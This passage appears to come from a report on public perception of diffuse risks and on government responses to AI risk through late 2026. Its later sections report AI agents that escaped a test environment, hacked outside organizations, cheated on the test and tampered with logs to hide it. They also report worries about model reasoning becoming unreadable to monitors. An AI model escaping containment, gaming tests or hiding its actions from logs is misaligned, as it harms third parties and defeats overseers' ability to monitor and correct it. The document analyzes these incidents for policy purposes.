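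### Playing for a known or unknown threshold

Climate negotiators have tried to create urgency by naming a limit the world must not cross. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested whether such a limit helps when nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. They had 400 German students play a game in groups of ten, without telling them it was about the climate.

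Each player started with €31, of which €11 was for buying chips that stood for cuts in emissions. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each of the ten players €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a target for the group and announced how many chips they intended to buy, but neither was binding.

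When the threshold is known to be 150 chips, the group does best if every player buys 15. Each player then spends €6, receives €7.50 from the group's purchases, and ends up with €32.50. If nobody buys any chips, each player ends up with €16. A player who buys 14 chips while the others buy 15 saves €1 but loses more than €15, so each player does best to buy 15 if the others do.

In another version, the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, and a computerized spinning wheel picked it after everyone had paid. Within that range, an extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the player who buys the chip. With the usual €0.05, the player gets back €0.20, far less than the €1 the chip costs. The chip is worth €2 to the whole group, so the group would do best to buy all 200, but each player gains by letting the others pay.

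When the threshold was known, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. When the threshold was known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten did. When the threshold was uncertain, groups bought an average of only 77 chips. Nine of the ten were certain to suffer the loss, and the tenth had a 93 percent chance of it. Players in these groups had pledged slightly more than those who knew the threshold, but 82 percent bought less than they had pledged.

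The payoffs also imply a limit on how uncertain the threshold can be before cooperation fails. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of R chips, one more chip lowers the risk by 1/R, so the chip is worth €15/R + €0.05 to its buyer. That equals the €1 price when R is 15.8. Cooperation should therefore hold when the range is narrower than about 16 chips and collapse when it is wider. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) compared five ranges, with ten groups for each.

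| Possible threshold (chips) | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The results changed close to the calculated point. In the 145-to-155 version, the six groups that fell short still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. When the range was only twice as wide, every group suffered the loss.

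Better science might narrow the range of possible thresholds over time, so Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested a warning that arrived halfway through a game. Groups of six Australian players contributed money over ten rounds and lost 90 percent of what they had left if the total fell below a threshold. The threshold was $120 for some groups and anywhere from $0 to $240 for the others. After five rounds, some of the uncertain groups learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and some that it lay between $108 and $132.

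Nine of ten groups contributed at least $120 when they knew the threshold, and three of ten did when it stayed uncertain. The vaguer warning raised the number only to four, while the more precise one raised it to seven. With so few groups, the increase from three to seven could be due to chance, but the more precise warning significantly increased contributions in the later rounds.

In all these games, players knew that a disaster was possible and at least roughly what it would cost them. The uncertain groups failed because no single contribution clearly made the difference between safety and loss, not because the danger was hard to imagine. This is a separate reason why diffuse risks can get weak responses, and frightening people more would not remove it.

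Unlike the players, real countries are unequal in wealth, emissions and expected damage, and they can punish each other. Climate damage also grows with each fraction of a degree, even if no threshold exists. Hurlstone and colleagues stress that scientists have not identified 2°C as the point where danger begins, so countries' uncertainty about the threshold is closer to the widest range in the table. Astronomers can usually refine an asteroid's impact odds within weeks, but climate scientists may not be able to locate a threshold precisely before the world crosses it.

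Barrett and Dannenberg therefore recommend changing countries' incentives instead of waiting for better warnings. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, whose trade restrictions made staying out more costly than joining, as long as enough other countries joined. Trade restrictions would be harder to use against greenhouse gases, because making and transporting almost any product releases them.

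## How the public sees the risks of AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer diffuse risk than ozone loss or climate change. Its possible harms range from lost jobs to human extinction, and no single event would show them all. In September 2026, 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This suggests that a lack of public fear is not the main reason diffuse risks draw weak responses. But AI ranked well behind the cost of living among voters' concerns before that November's congressional elections.

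### Where AI falls on the map

Researchers can place AI on the dimensions of dread and unknown risk only if the same people rate it and other hazards on the same scales. In April 2025, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues had 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, rate generative AI and six familiar online hazards in this way (*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

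Participants first rated each hazard's overall risk from 1 to 7, then rated the hazard on nine scales much like those of the 1978 study. The researchers averaged five of these nine ratings into a dread score and the other four into an unknown risk score.

| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of online credentials | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Online identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
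| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

AI stood out only for being unfamiliar. Its unknown risk score was almost a full point above the next highest, but it ranked fourth of seven on dread and second to last on overall risk. Carbone and colleagues put it in the high-dread corner of their map, although six of the seven dread scores lie within half a point of each other. Workers who dreaded AI more also thought it riskier (a correlation of 0.47), but their unknown risk ratings had almost no relation to how risky they thought it was (−0.05). The older surveys also found that unfamiliarity alone did little to make a hazard seem dangerous.

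The comparison probably makes AI look safer than a fairer comparison would. Malware and phishing are harmful by definition, while generative AI is a tool that many of these workers may have found useful. The questionnaire also defined generative AI by naming products such as ChatGPT, so they were rating chatbots and image generators rather than a future system that might escape human control. A survey about such a system could well produce a higher dread score. The workers also did not rate nuclear power or pandemics, so it is unclear where AI would rank among larger dangers.

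### Benefits count for more than risks

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), a larger German study, covered many more kinds of AI but did not measure dread. It surveyed 1,100 people, a sample that resembled the German population in age, gender and education. Each person rated a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as diagnose illness, run companies or destroy humanity. They rated how likely each outcome was, how risky for them personally, how useful, and how positive or negative overall.

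The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100. The average statement scored 35 for risk, −5 for benefit and −20 for overall value, so people saw AI's future as fairly risky and of doubtful use. They saw the most risk in criminals misusing AI (68), AI watching over people's private lives (67) and AI determining warfare (66).

The team then tested whether risk or benefit did more to shape the overall judgment. In an equation that predicted each statement's value from its risk and benefit ratings, benefit had a weight of 0.67 and risk −0.49. Together they accounted for 96 percent of the differences in value among statements. "Useful" and "positive" may mean nearly the same thing to many people, and the two ratings correlated at 0.90, so some of benefit's extra weight may come from this overlap.

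People's estimates of how likely a development was had no significant relation to the value they gave it. This is probably not probability neglect, because the question asked people to assume that the development had come true.

People who saw more risk in AI also tended to see less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64. Alhakami and Slovic found the same inverse relationship for other technologies.

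### What AI researchers expect

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, put the same statements to 119 academic AI researchers, most of them in Germany. The researchers rated the developments as more likely, less risky (19 against 35) and more useful (15 against −5) than the public did. Benefit weighed about three times as much as risk in the researchers' overall judgments, and about twice as much in the public's. The table shows some of the statements on which the two groups can be compared.

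| Within ten years, AI... | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Risk, experts | Risk, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| is more intelligent than humans | −6 | 18 | 16 | 49 |
| destroys many jobs | 57 | 46 | 46 | 49 |
| divides society | 44 | 42 | 58 | 47 |
| knows everything about me | 35 | 44 | 74 | 61 |

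Wiener expected experts to worry more than the public about catastrophes too rare to learn from. Here the experts worried less about the catastrophes and more about divided societies and lost privacy. This is only weak evidence against his prediction, because these experts develop the technology, and specialists in catastrophic risk might answer differently. The team invited about 450 researchers and kept 119. Each rated only 15 statements, so the expert averages in the table rest on about 25 answers each. The German public answered by the end of 2024, well before the warnings of 2026.

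The public's risk ratings are hard to take literally. People rated AI destroying humanity as a lower personal risk than AI knowing everything about them, even though the first would kill them. They may have rated extinction lower because they thought it unlikely, or answered without much thought. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that responses to such short statements reflect quick emotional reactions more than careful judgments.

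### AI among nine ways to end humanity

In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 American citizens about nine possible causes of human extinction. It drew respondents from a volunteer panel and weighted the answers to match the population.

| Possible cause of extinction | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
| A pandemic | 53% |
| Climate change | 52% |
| Artificial intelligence | 46% |
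| An act of God | 42% |
| An asteroid impact | 37% |
| A global inability to have children | 31% |
| An alien invasion | 25% |

Public worry does not follow how easily people can picture each threat. Nuclear weapons and asteroids both produce a sudden, visible explosion, yet the shares of people worried about them are 29 points apart. Climate change and AI are far more diffuse than an asteroid, but both worried more people. Of these three, the asteroid is also the only threat against which a government has tested a dedicated defense in space, so exceptional public fear can't explain that defense.

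Perceived likelihood doesn't explain the order either. When YouGov asked how likely each of the nine causes was to wipe out humanity, AI ranked seventh, at 44 percent, below asteroids. People may worry less about asteroids because they know astronomers watch for them, or because nobody is to blame for one, but the poll did not ask for reasons.

Sixty-three percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them, which suggests that finding a technology useful does not always make it seem safer. Age may account for some of the difference, because younger people probably used the tools more. Of adults under 30, 60 percent were concerned, twice the share among people 65 and older. In the German study, however, older people saw slightly more personal risk in AI. The groups most worried about themselves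 may therefore differ from those most worried about humanity.

### From one open letter to the warnings of 2026

The 2023 poll followed an open letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders, citing "profound risks to society and humanity", called for a pause of at least six months in developing certain large AI systems. By the fall of 2026 the warnings had become more specific. Quinnipiac's poll came after reports of rogue AI agents, programs that act on their own in ways their operators did not intend. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that even leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. President Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared it would give China an advantage.

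Concern about extinction rose between 2023 and 2026, but only on one side of politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives the shares who were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity:

| | 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

Cultural theory doesn't fully explain this gap. People who prize free enterprise tend to play down the dangers of industry, so the theory would predict that liberals were also more worried in 2023, but conservatives were slightly more worried then. In the meantime, a Republican president had taken the companies' side against regulation, so liberals could see AI as part of a dispute they were already having. That could explain the change and fits the timing, but the poll can't test it.

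Democrats and Republicans differed widely on how serious AI's risks are, and less on most other questions. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 percent of Democrats called the risks very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans. In the poll that Fortune covered, about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Most people in both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control.

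Of the adults Quinnipiac interviewed, 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed. Nearly three quarters had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Forty-seven percent wanted companies to slow down, and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reported that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it, and that most worried about models acting on their own to harm people.

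When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. German respondents had also ranked criminal misuse first. Crime and war are familiar, so people can picture what AI would add to them.

Much of this pessimism predates the warnings of September 2026. In March, 55 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53 percent did. In Britain, King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people in April and found that 41 percent were afraid of AI and 24 percent thought it was positive for humanity. British worry grew further after a week of warnings in September, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

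### How the question changes the answer

In 2023, YouGov found that 46 percent of Americans were concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race". In 2026, Quinnipiac found that 73 percent were concerned that future systems "could potentially threaten human survival". These figures aren't directly comparable, because someone who considers the danger remote can still be somewhat concerned about what AI could do. When YouGov repeated its own question, it found a smaller change than the gap between the two polls, and no change among conservatives.

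The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. One person may rate how bad extinction would be while another rates how likely it is, both using the same scale.

Naming a cause can also create concern. Early in YouGov's 2023 poll, 43 percent said they were concerned about the end of the human race from any cause. Later, 66 percent were concerned that nuclear weapons would cause it. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone worried about extinction by nuclear war is worried about extinction. The list of causes made the danger easier to imagine. In another survey, YouGov asked whether "a technology" would end the human race, without naming one, and 41 percent were concerned.

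Some changes in the wording and order of questions matter less than critics expect. An earlier YouGov poll of 20,810 adults asked about AI overtaking human intelligence, and about the open letter's fears, before asking about extinction. People complained that this order would alarm respondents. In the second poll, YouGov dropped the question about AI's intelligence and asked about a pause only after asking about extinction. The share concerned about AI was again 46 percent. YouGov also tested three versions of a question about a six-month pause. Support was 57 percent when the question gave no arguments, 61 percent when it included the letter's warning, and 60 percent when it included both the warning and its critics' reply.

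The answers a survey offers can have a larger effect. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let Americans pick up to three likely causes of extinction, and only 26 percent picked a pandemic, about half the share who had been concerned about one in 2023. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, gives a similar example from a Pew Research Center survey that offered a middle answer between "more concerned than excited" about AI and the reverse. In that survey, 37 percent of respondents chose the middle answer.

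Roser compared five surveys that recruited people at random, excluding volunteer panels like YouGov's, which can give badly distorted results. In one extreme case, 20 percent of young Americans in a volunteer poll agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but Pew found 3 percent when it asked a random sample. In all five surveys, more people were negative about AI than positive, whatever the question. In Pew's AI survey, 52 percent were mainly concerned and 9 percent mainly excited, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021. It is therefore well established that public opinion of AI leans negative, but the exact share of people who fear extinction remains uncertain.

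### A worry that few voters put first

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Around 60 percent were concerned about losing control of AI, but when people ranked society's problems, they put AI below unemployment, war, mental health and climate change.

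That survey is too old to show the effect of the 2026 warnings. Election polls from that fall suggest that AI had become more prominent without overtaking the usual issues. Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026), in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, surveyed 3,917 registered voters for Pew around the start of October and found them increasingly unhappy with the economy and the war with Iran. The economy was their top issue, according to Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*. At Gallup, Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest. In the most direct comparison, the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

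Voters who did care about AI had little guidance on whom to support. In the AP-NORC poll that Fortune covered, few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI, although 67 percent disapproved of Trump's record on it. Politicians gain little from an issue that voters rank low and don't associate with either party.

Data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, gave the technology a tangible form in election campaigns and became prominent in several major races. EconoTimes cites a poll in which 72 percent opposed having one in their own community. A data center has an address, and neighbors can attend a meeting about it. They may object to its noise or electricity use and have no opinion on rogue agents, so their opposition could restrict construction without making AI itself safer.

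### Do warnings about extinction persuade people?

Trippenbach and colleagues, advocates who want public pressure for AI regulation, argue that campaigners should talk less about extinction. To find the themes most likely to produce that pressure, they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. This forced people to choose between messages, whereas an ordinary rating scale would have let them call every message important.

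Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while those about inequality and mental health did poorly. Messages about extinction ranked last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The paper offers three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of very fast progress in AI seem unrealistic. And they pay more attention to things they can connect with their own lives. Internet searches seem to support the last point. Few people searched for "AI regulation" after the well-known warnings about extinction, but searches rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides that followed conversations with chatbots.

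Nuclear war is a counterexample to the idea that people avoid thinking about AI's risks because those risks remind them of death. It reminds people of death at least as strongly as AI does, yet Trippenbach and colleagues count *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on the United States, among the productions that successfully mobilized the public. They argue that nuclear war was not abstract to people in 1983, who knew pictures of Hiroshima and many of whom remembered bombed cities. That is reasonable, but it attributes the weaker response to AI mainly to lack of experience and makes the avoidance of death look less important. The American survey of beliefs about the end of the world is also evidence against the avoidance explanation, since people who expected the end soon were more willing to support drastic action.

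The message test also only ranks messages against each other, so the one in last place may still persuade people. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message can sharply lower the theme's average. An odd line about AI as a therapist did this to mental health, whose other two messages did neither well nor badly. Choosing a message as compelling is also much easier than writing to a politician. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely connected that worry with political action and instead thought it was up to them to retrain.

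Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a related fear, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three experiments in which a total of 10,800 people read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe and did not reduce concern about present harms, which worried people more throughout. The two studies are compatible, because a warning about extinction can make people more worried and still be less effective than a message about their children.

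Who gives the warning also seems to matter. Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, told people to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had said they should. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. YouGov's trend shows a similar split, though much else happened in the three years it covers.

The same research found that people supported all six policies it tested whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The firm's proposals include a "kill switch" to turn AI off in a crisis and stronger export controls on AI chips. Someone may want a kill switch because of fraud, lost jobs or distrust of the companies, without believing that AI could end humanity. Advocates may therefore gain little by persuading more people to fear extinction. Most people already support these policies, and the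 harder task is to make AI one of the few issues that decide how people vote.

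## What governments have done about AI risk

By December 2026 the European Union and three American states had passed binding rules aimed at catastrophic AI risk, but the US Congress had not. AI companies still face more legal duties than anyone faces over asteroids, where the main statute binds only NASA. The response to AI is much weaker in funding and staffing, and weakest in the power to stop a dangerous system.

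### Rules for present harms

Most AI law deals with harms that are already happening. Since January 2026 Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, and Colorado's law on automated decisions about people takes effect in January 2027, according to AI Law Tracker. California requires large AI companies to help people recognize pictures and recordings made by AI. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made by AI. The largest part of the EU's AI Act also deals with existing harms. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their behavior, and sets conditions for sensitive uses such as hiring.

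These laws protect people who can usually tell that something has happened to them, such as a rejected job applicant. They would do little about a system that its own developer could not control. Counting every AI law as action against catastrophe would greatly overestimate how much governments have done to prevent one.

China's binding rules are mostly of this kind too. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require companies to keep banned content out of the chatbots they offer to the public. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment, and their operators must register the algorithms. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content. A Chinese technical committee discussed loss of human control in a safety framework that year, but the framework is voluntary. The 2023 measures exempt systems that a company develops but doesn't offer to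 the public. Chinese regulators therefore have a power over public release that no American agency has, but they use it mainly to control information.

### Europe's duties for the most capable models

The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice from 2025, which lists loss of control as one of the risks to assess. Like the 1 percent rule for asteroids, the computing threshold triggers duties without a new political decision. But the amount of computing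 used in training is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

These duties began in August 2025, a year before anyone could enforce them. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office does this work with advice from a panel of 60 independent experts the Commission appointed in June, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

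### Three state laws and no federal one

California's governor signed the first American law on catastrophic AI risk, Senate Bill 53, in September 2025. It covers "frontier" models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. They must also summarize for the state the risks they find in models they use only internally. The fine for a violation is at most $1 million, which is little for companies of this size.

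According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the law lets companies design their own safety practices because they have most of the technical knowledge, but it requires them to disclose the evidence so that officials can check it. New York passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, with new reporting requirements for large developers (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). All three laws rely on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, and none requires a company to get the state's permission before releasing a model.

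Congress has produced many AI proposals but little law. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate group recommended that the country spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and building safeguards, but Congress did little to follow up, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026). In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a federal framework that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Senate negotiators produced a stronger draft in September. It would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state laws, Stan reports in *Senate AI bill would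 let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

Trading the states' modest existing laws for a federal power to block models could leave the country with less protection than it has now. The federal power would depend on an administration willing to use it. The statute that established the White House pandemic office, for example, achieved little when a president left the office empty.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest, with a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator sets safety rules. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) objects that the bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, which some existing models have. Also in November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. *What the Blue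 Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January, which improves the chances of some federal law, though President Trump could still veto it.

### A $10 million testing center

The United States tests advanced models at a small center in the Commerce Department, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after the president's preferred term for AI. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The British institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. The European AI Office had more than 125 people that year, though part of its job is to promote AI in Europe.

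Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion in combined capital spending in 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). At that rate, they spend as much as CAISSI's annual budget every seven minutes. The comparison isn't quite fair, because companies expect data centers to earn money, and testing a model costs far less than building one. NASA's planetary defense program is a better comparison, since it also exists to find a danger early. Its 2023 budget was more than 13 times CAISSI's. Other federal agencies and laboratories also work on AI safety, so the true gap is smaller, but CAISSI is the office the government has charged with assessing new models.

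CAISI has also had trouble keeping its leaders. In April the government hired a director and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) reports. The center stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to a news report summarized in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

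Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften the center's findings to please the industry. Others hoped that being closer to the president would bring the center more attention and money. Either could happen, but if the center doesn't publish, outsiders can't tell. OpenAI, whose models CAISSI would test, has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

Congress could make the center's future more secure. In June, a House committee advanced Obernolte's bill to establish it in law and authorize funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). As with NASA's 2005 search law, Congress would have to provide the money in a separate budget decision.

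### What governments can inspect and what they can stop

The table compares legal powers over advanced models in late 2026.

| Authority | What it can inspect | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| British AI Security Institute | Models that companies agree to share, some before release | Nothing |
| American CAISSI | Models that companies agree to share | Nothing |
| European Commission | Documents and models, on demand | Sale or use of a model in the EU |
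| California | Published safety plans, incident reports, summaries of internal risks | Nothing directly; it can seek fines |
| Chinese regulators | Services for the public, before release | Public release |

Governments have far more practice inspecting AI models than stopping them. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested a series of models, some before release. The European Commission's power to withdraw a model from the market is only months old, and nobody knows how well it would work. Withdrawal would not stop the company from running the model internally, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Asteroid defense had a similar gap until the DART mission, since astronomers could track asteroids but nobody had tried to deflect one.

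Inspection may also become harder. Testers learn much from the written reasoning that many models produce before they act. At a Senate hearing in September, a senator asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people can't interpret. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing company Apollo Research, answered "Minus 12 months", according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). A year earlier, researchers had found that one OpenAI model's reasoning was not entirely in English and could not be fully understood. Hobbhahn said there was no reliable technical solution yet.

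### When AI agents left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents to test their hacking skills. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the break-in. They had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. Painter called the break-in "just an offshoot" of that larger effort. Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had also reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations.

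Officials in Washington took their most visible steps in September. On September 10, Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI and called its leaders' decisions "reckless", according to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026). The same day, Democrat Chris Van Hollen asked the company to let federal cybersecurity agencies examine information about its models. OpenAI replied that it had investigated, published a detailed report and strengthened its security.

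On September 29 President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor to check them, and a board committee to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned a board of about ten people to oversee it. The text left open whether these steps might later become law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

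That same day a nonprofit group sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law, seeking a court order to bar the company's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". At a Senate hearing the next day, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman declined to attend, Hawley argued that companies should pay for the damage their systems cause. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, finds no clear answer on whether existing federal law makes them liable. The law professor Paul Ohm told the senators that intent is one difficulty. Criminal laws usually require proof that a person meant to do something, and no person may have intended what the agents did.

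### The first test of the AI Act

The European Commission had an advantage over Congress because it needed no new law and its powers took effect just after OpenAI's disclosure. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On October 9 the Commission convened a special meeting of its expert panel on loss-of-control incidents. Five days later Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in Dublin that enforcement had begun and that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

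Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The main legal question is whether the AI Act applies to a company's own tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this question when it first reported the escapes. The act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Both escapes happened during tests, so some lawyers think the act doesn't cover them. But the act also requires developers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development, sale or use. On that reading, a company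 that lets agents escape has failed in a duty it already had.

The exemption made more sense when people assumed that a model could do harm only after its release. An agent that can break out of a test can harm outsiders before then. If the lawyers are right, the law with the strongest powers doesn't apply where both incidents began. California's law goes further, since it requires companies to report on the risks of internal use. But it counts loss of control as a reportable incident only if someone is killed or injured, or if the model also deceived its developer in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk.

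### Did the escapes work as a warning?

The escapes had considerable signal value. Hobbhahn told the senators, "These are our warning shots", and an OpenAI spokesperson called the Hugging Face break-in a warning about increasingly capable AI. As at Three Mile Island, nobody died, but the break-in cast doubt on the methods every company uses to contain its models.

The break-in was less clearly a focusing event. OpenAI disclosed it in July, but the two senators did not write to the company until September 10. Two days earlier, the AI researcher Jacob Coxon had publicly resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. The Associated Press thought lawmakers were responding to the resignation too, so it is impossible to say how much the break-in would have achieved alone.

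By December the results were an investigation, a hearing, a voluntary accord, a lawsuit and some formal questions from Brussels. None is a new binding rule like those that followed Three Mile Island, but it is too early to conclude that AI will turn out differently. The reaction to the AI agents was faster than the one to the asteroid near miss of 1989, after which Congress took about 18 months to ask for two workshops.

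Asteroids and AI also differ in how the public learns of a near miss. Astronomers in many countries can see an asteroid, and anyone in Chelyabinsk could see the meteor. AI incidents happen on companies' computers, so the public usually depends on the company or the victim to report them. Senator Andy Kim worried that many never become public. The companies that would face regulation therefore often decide whether an AI incident can become a focusing event.

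### Is the response too weak?

People who find the response too weak can point out that AI is changing faster than governments act. Hobbhahn told the senators that companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years, and that models are improving faster than the tools for monitoring them. Congress has had the 2024 recommendations for more than two years. If AI systems begin to design their successors with little human supervision, a mistake may be impossible to correct afterward, as Wiener argued about the rarest catastrophes. The 2026 escapes add evidence that developers can lose control of agents even during a test, when they are presumably watching closely. The American and British testers can't stop a model. The European regulator can, but it may have no authority over the tests.

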